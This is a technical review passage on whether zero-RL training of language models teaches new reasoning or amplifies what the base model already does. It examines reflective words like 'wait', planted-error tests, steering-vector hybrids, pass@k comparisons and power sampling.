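Some of these words are weak evidence of reflection, since "but" and "however" are common in any explanation. The counts were also raw totals, as Kou and colleagues point out. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer over the same period, perhaps partly because of GRPO's length bias, and a longer answer contains more of almost every word. A sudden jump in the use of one word is harder to explain by length alone.

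DeepSeek concludes that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies" when it has the right incentives. Whether R1-Zero developed reflection during reinforcement learning depends on what the base model was already doing.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already produced reflections. Earlier critics had found reflective words in the base models used for open-source reproductions but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu's team ran it on 500 MATH problems with DeepSeek's own template. They combined a keyword search with a check by a language model to count reflections, because a keyword can appear in an answer that contains no reflection.

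DeepSeek-V3-Base produced a fair number of reflections, and so did nearly all the other base models tested, including those from the Qwen2.5 family. In one answer, the model writes "Aha!" when it spots a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it interrupts itself with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The model most likely learned to write that stage direction from people's writing.

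*From Emergence to Control* (2025) examined a much smaller base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also reflected while solving MATH-500 problems, though far less often than a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The researchers found that the base model's internal states differed between reflective and non-reflective text, so it represented the distinction though it rarely wrote reflectively. Kou and colleagues' survey of earlier work also lists *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, among the studies that found reflective behaviour before reinforcement learning.

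These findings show that R1-Zero's base model reflected before reinforcement learning. But Liu's team also ran R1-Zero on the same problems and found that it reflected more often than the base model, so the training did change its behavior.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

To trace one reflective word through the training histories of many models, Kou and colleagues sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 trained models and counted "wait" in all its spellings. This is a crude measure of reflection, but a simple program can apply it to any model's answers without a judge. They treated the word as absent if it occurred less than once per 20,000 tokens.

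Their main result is that "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 zero-RL runs that started from the nine base models without the word. These are the runs with the median gain of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model used "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The models did not switch to "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" either. In the team's own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" was almost the only word of this type that opened a sentence.

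The table shows how the word changed at different stages of training, including the one exception among the 18 runs:

| Model | Training stage | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Zero RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B (exception) | Zero RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
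| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Zero RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked it. The wording of the traces also seems to carry over. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, an Nvidia model, rarely writes "wait" but opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" extremely often.

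OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has the most complete history because the institute has released versions from every stage of training. The 7-billion-weight model hardly used "wait" after ordinary pretraining. It learned to use the word during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which here included reasoning traces meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Zero RL then more than doubled the word's frequency.

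This timing fits the view that the word comes from the data, but it does not prove that the traces were responsible. Before mid-training, the model solved almost none of the MATH-500 problems, so it had few solutions in which to reconsider a step. Mid-training gave it both the word and the ability to solve problems. A panel of annotators read 27 occurrences of the word from after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective.

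Reinforcement learning does not always increase the frequency of a word the base model already uses. Kou's team trained the same OLMo 3 base model for 400 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, and the frequency of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting level. The Allen Institute's own run had raised it to 1.58 times that level after the same number of steps. The final figure of 12.68 also depends on how the researchers sampled the answers. At a lower temperature, which makes the model pick likely tokens more often, the same model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit.

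In another experiment, Kou's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,", which raised the word's frequency to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training might have removed the word by favouring shorter answers. But the word also disappeared from completed answers in a repeat with a much higher limit, so using it apparently earned this model no extra reward.

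### The exception

The exception among the 18 runs, General-Reasoner, started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the word appeared 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly where the model corrected itself, as in "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen3, one stage of pretraining used extra reasoning and synthetic data, but it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces.

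Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report a much larger change with the same base model. Their GRPO run raised the use of "Wait" from about 0.3 to 5.7 times per answer on AIME problems. Adjusted for average answer length, the rate rose from roughly 0.09 to 0.9 per 1,000 tokens. The starting rate is slightly above Kou's threshold, so by that standard the base model already used the word. Kou's team had measured the base model's rate at 0.02 or less on MATH-500 problems.

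When Kou's team ran their own GRPO training on Qwen3-4B-Base, the word's frequency briefly reached 0.08 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 0.03. Three training runs from the same base model therefore produced different results: the word was nearly absent after one, occasional after another and fairly common after the third. These results suggest that some base models have a small tendency to write the word, which a particular training recipe may or may not amplify.

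The trained model in Zhang's experiment also opened its answers with "Alright, I have this problem...", while its base model opened in many ways. Zhang's team cites earlier work that describes "Alright" as a cue from Qwen3's training data. If that is right, this run amplified at least one inherited phrase, which makes it more plausible that "Wait" was inherited too.

### Checking without the word, and the word without checking

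Kou's word count shows where a word came from, but not where the ability to check came from. A model can write "wait" and carry on exactly as before, or it can check a result by writing "16 × 6 = 96, which matches". The 17 runs without the word may have produced models that check their work using different words.

To find out what the word signals, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. For Beth's cookies, the correct version would contain 8 × 12 = 96 and the copy might contain 8 × 12 = 86. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether it wrote a word such as "wait" within the next two sentences. They counted the word as a hit if it followed an error and as a false alarm if it followed correct steps.

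A model that wrote "wait" everywhere would have many hits, but just as many false alarms. The researchers therefore used a standard measure of how well a signal separates the two cases:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and $d'$ is zero when the word is equally likely after correct and incorrect steps. For "wait" alone, the OLMo 3 results were:

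| | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After zero RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The base model already reacted to errors. After reinforcement learning, it caught many more of them, and its false alarms rose by much less. Before the experiment, Kou's team had wrongly predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common. This is some of the best evidence that zero RL can improve reflection as well as make reflective words more common. However, it comes from one training run and covers only planted arithmetic errors, and a hit means only that the model flagged a problem, whether or not it fixed it.

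By the end of training, the model also raised false alarms, writing "wait" after a quarter of the error-free openings. On one problem that it solved both before and after training, its uses of "wait" rose from 10 to 36. The later solution includes "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right. Chains such as "Wait, wait", which resemble the opening of DeepSeek's aha moment, also became almost twice as common among its uses of the word.

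Reflection is difficult to judge directly. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label four behaviours in their models' answers, including backtracking, in which a model identifies an error and changes its method, and verification, in which it checks an intermediate result. This method can detect a check that contains no telltale word, but it relies on GPT-4o's judgement. Kou's team tested two other language models as judges on 60 sentences that a panel had labelled by consensus. According to the panel, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% late in zero RL. One judge's labels also showed a rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled sentences in the base model's text as revisions when the panel did not.

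The panel's figures support the idea that OLMo 3 really revised its work more often after reinforcement learning. But with so few sentences, the true share after training could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%.

### Do reflections change answers?

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's more frequent reflections did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This is hard to interpret, because a model may reflect most on the problems it finds hardest. Reflection could therefore improve its answers and still not go with higher accuracy.

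In their survey of research on reflection, Kou and colleagues report that reflections written after a first answer mostly confirm it, and that blocking words like "wait" only slightly reduces the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. The survey also cites contrary evidence that reflections tend to occur where a model's internal states indicate a change in its answer. Blocking specific words is also a weak test of reflection, since the model can still check its work using other words.

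Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and added reflective words to a base model, Qwen3-4B. On 120 AIME problems, the base model averaged 10.0% and the version trained with zero RL averaged 19.3%. From the places where the two models differed, the team derived a rule for inserting "Wait", for example when the base model starts a new section right after a formula. Applying the rule lowered the base model's accuracy to 4.5%. In another test, they inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. Accuracy was 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model used the word almost six times per answer.

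Imitating the trained model's vocabulary doesn't reproduce its accuracy. But these rules insert the word whether or not anything needs checking, so they may interrupt reasoning that was going well. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much a pause in the right place helps.

In another experiment by the same team, the base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the program used the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the way from the base model to the trained one. Starting every answer with "Alright", with no further help, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

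The researchers examined successful answers to 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. "Wait" and similar words made up under 3% of the borrowed tokens, and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. This count may understate the importance of the reflective words, because a single one can change the rest of the answer. In one example, the trained model's "Wait" comes right after a total and leads to a check for double counting. Nobody has yet separated the effect of such words from that of the other replacements.

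### Knowing how and knowing when

If the base model can already check a result or abandon a bad approach, reinforcement learning might mainly teach it when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this idea by trying to build a reasoning model from a base model and a mechanism for deciding when to use each of these skills.

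The researchers first needed a list of the things a reasoning model does. As a model works through a problem, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. They averaged these over each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. This is a small network that describes each sentence using a few categories from a short list. The final lists had between 5 and 15 categories. A language model then named the categories by reading example sentences.

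Next, they looked for a way to trigger each category in the base model. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's solutions and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the base model's activations to push it towards the reasoning model's prediction.

The finished hybrid lets the base model write the answer. If both models predict the same next token, nothing happens. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category is called for, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. A small network sets the strength of the push. The researchers then measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

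$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

With Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-weight model on MATH-500, for example, the base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid closed about 60% of the gap between the base and reasoning models (20.7 of 34.7 points).

The table shows the recovery for the four zero-RL models and, for comparison, for two 32-billion-parameter models trained on reasoning traces. The last column covers another 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark.

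| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B (traces, then RL) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76% for the zero-RL models and 11% for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 11% figure matches their results only if it includes QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while learning from another model's traces gives it new ones.

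Control experiments suggest that it matters when the vectors are applied and which ones are chosen. The full hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap for the two zero-RL models in these tests, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500. With randomly chosen categories, it recovered only 20% to 28%. With meaningless vectors of the same size, it did worse than the base model. When the vectors were applied at random places, the smaller hybrid did worse than its base model and the larger one recovered 28%.

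The average of 76% makes the case look stronger than it is, because it depends heavily on the small models and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. For the 7-billion and 32-billion-weight models, the hybrid leaves about half of the gap on harder mathematics unexplained. These runs also improved most on those problems, so the unexplained half is substantial. It could be new ability, or a kind of timing that a list of 15 categories is too coarse to capture.

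The vectors may also contain some of what reinforcement learning added, not just what the base model knew, because the researchers trained them to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens. They could not have stored solutions, since a handful of vectors can hold only so much and the hybrid used them on only 5% to 12% of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery in the comparison with distilled models may mean only that their method failed to find suitable vectors.

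Zhang's experiment suggests that what the trained model writes matters as well as when it writes it. After an "Alright" opening, accuracy was 14.7% when the program used the base model's most likely token at the places where the models disagreed, and 18.4% when it used the trained model's token. Knowing where a decision mattered helped a little, but most of the benefit beyond the opening came from the trained model's choice of token. To test Venhoff's view more directly, Zhang and colleagues suggest having a program borrow only the reflective words, at places chosen by the trained model, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

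All four of Venhoff's zero-RL models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, and Kou's team found that the two larger ones practically never write "wait". So these models did not need the best-known sign of reflection to learn whatever they learned about when to use their abilities.

### What is left of the claim of self-discovery

Tests on R1-Zero's base model show that R1-Zero inherited reflection. DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose pretraining data included worked reasoning, already wrote "wait" and reconsidered its steps before reinforcement learning. The aha moment was a more frequent and perhaps more dramatic version of this behavior.

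Even if reinforcement learning did not invent reflection, it may have made an inherited habit more common because the habit led to more correct answers. Human writing contains many habits, some useful for mathematics and many not, and training could select among them by trial and error without anyone specifying which to keep. Kou's experiment with the planted word is a small example of the same selection working in the other direction.

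Even this claim lacks direct proof for R1-Zero. The rising word counts could reflect better checking, more frequent checking or plain verbosity, and the improvement in error detection was measured in OLMo 3, which has about a hundredth as many weights. The planted-error test could settle part of the question, since it needs only a model's answers to prepared solutions. Liu's team ran both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, so other researchers could compare how often each one detects planted errors such as 8 × 12 = 86.

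## Does the training solve problems that the base model cannot?

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among habits that the base model already had, it may also mostly select among solutions that the base model could already produce. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but these averages do not show whether the model can now solve problems that it could not solve before training. Researchers call it discovery when a model comes to solve problems that its base model does not solve in any practical number of attempts, and sharpening when training only makes the base model's occasional solutions more likely. To tell the two apart, they let the base model and the trained model try each problem many times.

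### Counting solutions over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k sampled attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails every time with probability $(1-p)^k$, and its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
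| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail at k = 1, but it has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once at k = 256. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90%, the gain is 89 points at k = 1 but less than 8 points at k = 256. Sharpening should therefore produce a large lead at small k that shrinks as k grows.

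In practice nobody knows $p$. Drawing k attempts and noting whether one succeeds gives a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the $c_i$ right answers to each problem $x_i$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain no right answer. For example, with 3 right answers in 256 attempts, pass@16 is 17.7%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. Substituting $c_i/n$ for $p$ in the simpler formula would give results that are slightly too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, however, there is only one possible group, so each problem counts as 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, and a single lucky answer can decide the score.

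### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to make the best-known case for sharpening. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at the NeurIPS conference.

For mathematics, they compared zero-RL models with their base models. Most of the zero-RL models were from SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and from Llama-3.1-8B. The others were DAPO's 32-billion-weight model and Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each zero-RL model and its base model got the same prompts, with no worked examples. The value of k went up to 128 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva (a set of quantitative problems), and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

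With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models were ahead, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO initially led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but they also lost that lead as k increased.

The pattern was the same in programming and in problems with images, but only the mathematics results apply directly to zero RL. Zero RL is unstable on programming and image problems, so there the researchers compared reinforcement learning with models that had already been fine-tuned.

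Yue's team also ran its own training on Qwen2.5-7B, to see how coverage changes over time. The model practised with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and the researchers held back another 821 for testing:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, practised (pass@1 / pass@256) | Omni-MATH, held back (pass@1 / pass@256) | MATH-500 (pass@1 / pass@256) |
|---|---|---|---|
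| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By step 450, the model was almost three times as accurate on the held-back problems as at the start of training, but when given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved about 43 fewer of them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

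However, the run used only 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had seen each one about 29 times by the end, and its accuracy on them was much higher than on new problems. Some of the lost coverage may come from training repeatedly on so few problems. The team also compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and all six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256. The margins were between one and six problems, so they are no evidence that the trained models can solve problems the base model cannot, but they do not fit the team's statement that base models surpass trained ones on every benchmark.

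### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem, because the curves can cross even if each model solves some problems that the other misses. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, a trained coding model solved one that its fine-tuned starting model had not, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

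They then asked how likely the base model would be to write the trained model's answers. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{p_t}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives the $t$-th token after reading the problem and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. The trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so by this measure they were typical of what the base model writes.

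This is weaker evidence than the lists of problems. The researchers tested only two AIME problems, and perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lowering ten of those probabilities to 0.001 raises the perplexity only to about 1.34, although the base model would almost never produce all ten of those tokens.

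Yue's team attributes sharpening to the pretrained model that training starts from. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without one, but a language model needs it to earn any reward. Most of the language model's attempts then stay close to text that pretraining made likely, and those that stray from it are likely to be nonsense and score zero.

The lower variety of the trained model's answers only partly explains why it loses at large k. Raising its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead.

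By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of k tested. The researchers conclude that training on a teacher's traces can give a model reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning did not produce.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

When k is large, a model has many chances to be right by accident. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 0.1% chance per attempt. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of them, and a base model's guesses are better than random.

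Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of its attempts. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model solved six problems this rarely, four of them soundly.

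These checks suggest that luck does not explain most of the base model's coverage, but the numbers are small and the standard was not always strict. For example, the team presents as correct a solution to a problem about what the 900 residents of "Aimeville" own. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, and the model arrives at the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so readers may disagree about whether to accept the solution.

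In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used it to compare DAPO's model with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, a pair that Yue's team had also tested. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

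There were too many solutions for people to read, so the researchers had a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge is itself a reasoning model, and it may approve a trained model's explicit solutions more often than a base model's terser ones, even when both are sound.

Wen's team also offers a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning, although the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose that a share $p_c$ of the model's attempts is soundly reasoned, that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, and that flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are then

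$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound attempts average +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36. A flawed attempt that happens to be right still earns a positive advantage, but flawed attempts fail often enough that training discourages them overall.

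The proof explains why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning, but it does not support discovery over sharpening, because it shows only that sound reasoning becomes more common where the model already produces some. If $p_c$ is zero for a problem, there is no sound attempt to reinforce. The experimental result can also be read as sharpening, since the base model may already reason soundly to the end on rare occasions, and training then makes it do so routinely.

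Guessing is not a problem in programming, where code has to pass a whole set of tests, but the results there conflict. Yue's team again found that the base model overtakes the trained model when both get enough attempts. Wen and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found that training improved pass@k up to k = 1,024 and gave a lasting lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems.

### Longer training and new combinations

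Researchers at Nvidia attribute the crossing to short, narrow training. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep the run stable. They report that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the Nvidia team found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and Yue's team had found that distillation widens coverage by itself. The result therefore shows what reinforcement learning can add after distillation, and is weaker evidence about zero RL.

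Nobody can be sure which ordinary mathematics problems a base model saw during pretraining, so some researchers construct tasks that no web page contains. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that transform strings. They first taught a model to apply each function on its own, then used reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another. The model learned to solve combinations it had never seen, including some that nested more functions than any it had practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

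This is a clearer case of learning something new than any result on AIME, because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. However, the new skill was combining parts that the model had already learned through fine-tuning. Whether anything similar happens in zero RL on mathematics depends on how many hard problems require new combinations of familiar steps, and how many require a step that the base model lacks.

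Results on puzzles of adjustable difficulty suggest a similar conclusion. Wen and colleagues report that Shojaee and colleagues (2025) saw the usual pass@k pattern on mathematics but a different one on highly complex puzzles.

### Getting the gain without any training

If a base model already contains the solutions, a better way of sampling might bring them out without reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this idea. Their method draws answers from what they call a power distribution, which raises the base model's probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results:

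$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely answers of 0.06 each, while opening B has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer. Raising the two opening probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to one gives A about 84%. Doing the same with the probabilities of the complete answers gives B more than 99%. The power distribution therefore gives more weight to openings that lead to at least one highly probable answer.

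No program can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling methods. Their program repeatedly has the model rewrite a draft from some point onward, then keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable the two versions are. The method needs extra computation for every answer, but no training, answer key or reward.

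Karan and Du report that a single answer obtained this way was as accurate as one from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more so. They take this to mean that base models can do more than ordinary sampling shows.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on three other base models and their zero-RL versions. They used Karan and Du's settings, with $\alpha = 4$, and limited every answer to 8,192 tokens. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

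| Test | Base model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After zero RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.10 | 73.45 | 84.37 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 75.98 | 78.53 | 89.26 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15 | 49.65 | 59.27 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

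Power sampling improved MATH-500 scores for all three models, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. It brought no consistent improvement on AIME. It clearly beat ordinary sampling there in only one case, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, and its score was hardly better than the 13.33% from always taking the most probable next token.

Power sampling also did not solve more problems than ordinary sampling. Given eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the MATH-500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling therefore behaved like pure sharpening of the base distribution, which fell well short of reinforcement learning on these models.

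The token limit may have disadvantaged the method on hard problems. The share of AIME answers that never reached a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that searches for probable text can easily get stuck in it.

### A few decisions that carry most of the gain

Zhang's hybrid, a base model that takes about 4% of its tokens from the trained one, recovered most of the trained model's gain on 120 AIME problems. Those tokens changed the rest of the answer as well. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and well above the base model's 3,248. The result also held on MATH-500, where the hybrid recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three pairs of models.

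This supports the worry about perplexity to some extent. Reinforcement learning can change the outcome by altering only a few token choices, and an average over the whole answer would barely change as a result.

Zhang's team also measured how many problems each system could reach in up to 256 attempts:

| System | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 61.64 |
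| Qwen3-4B, zero RL | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 61.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 68.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero RL | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 66.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 72.50 |

The base and trained models follow the pattern that Yue's team described, and their curves meet at around 256 attempts. The hybrid does not follow this pattern, because it is nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt and solves more problems than either model within 256 attempts.

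A plausible reason is that the hybrid kept more variety than the trained model. Across 16 answers to a problem, the 4-billion-weight base model used an average of 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. Splitting attempts between the two models did not have the same effect. When the researchers used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, pass@1 matched the hybrid's, but pass@256 was 61.45%.

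The hybrid solves about seven more of the 120 problems than the trained model, a lead with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, since that interval just includes zero. The hybrid also runs two models for every token, so it uses more computation than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

Even so, the experiment weakens one step in the argument that training only sharpens the base model. Yue's team took the trained model's poor results at large k as a sign that it had learned nothing beyond its base model. In Zhang's test, the trained model's choices helped more at large k than its own answers suggested, because those answers were also less varied. Zhang's team does not claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written.

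### Ring-Zero's two phases

Tang and colleagues argue that discovery happens first and sharpening follows. Using the method of Yue's team, they tracked pass@1024 early in the training of Ring-Zero. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. On their account, the model first finds reasoning patterns that lay dormant after pretraining, then learns to use them reliably.

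Although training reinforces only successful attempts, it can help a model solve problems that the base model almost never solves, because what the model learns on problems it sometimes solves may carry over to them. If this raises the chance of solving such a problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%.

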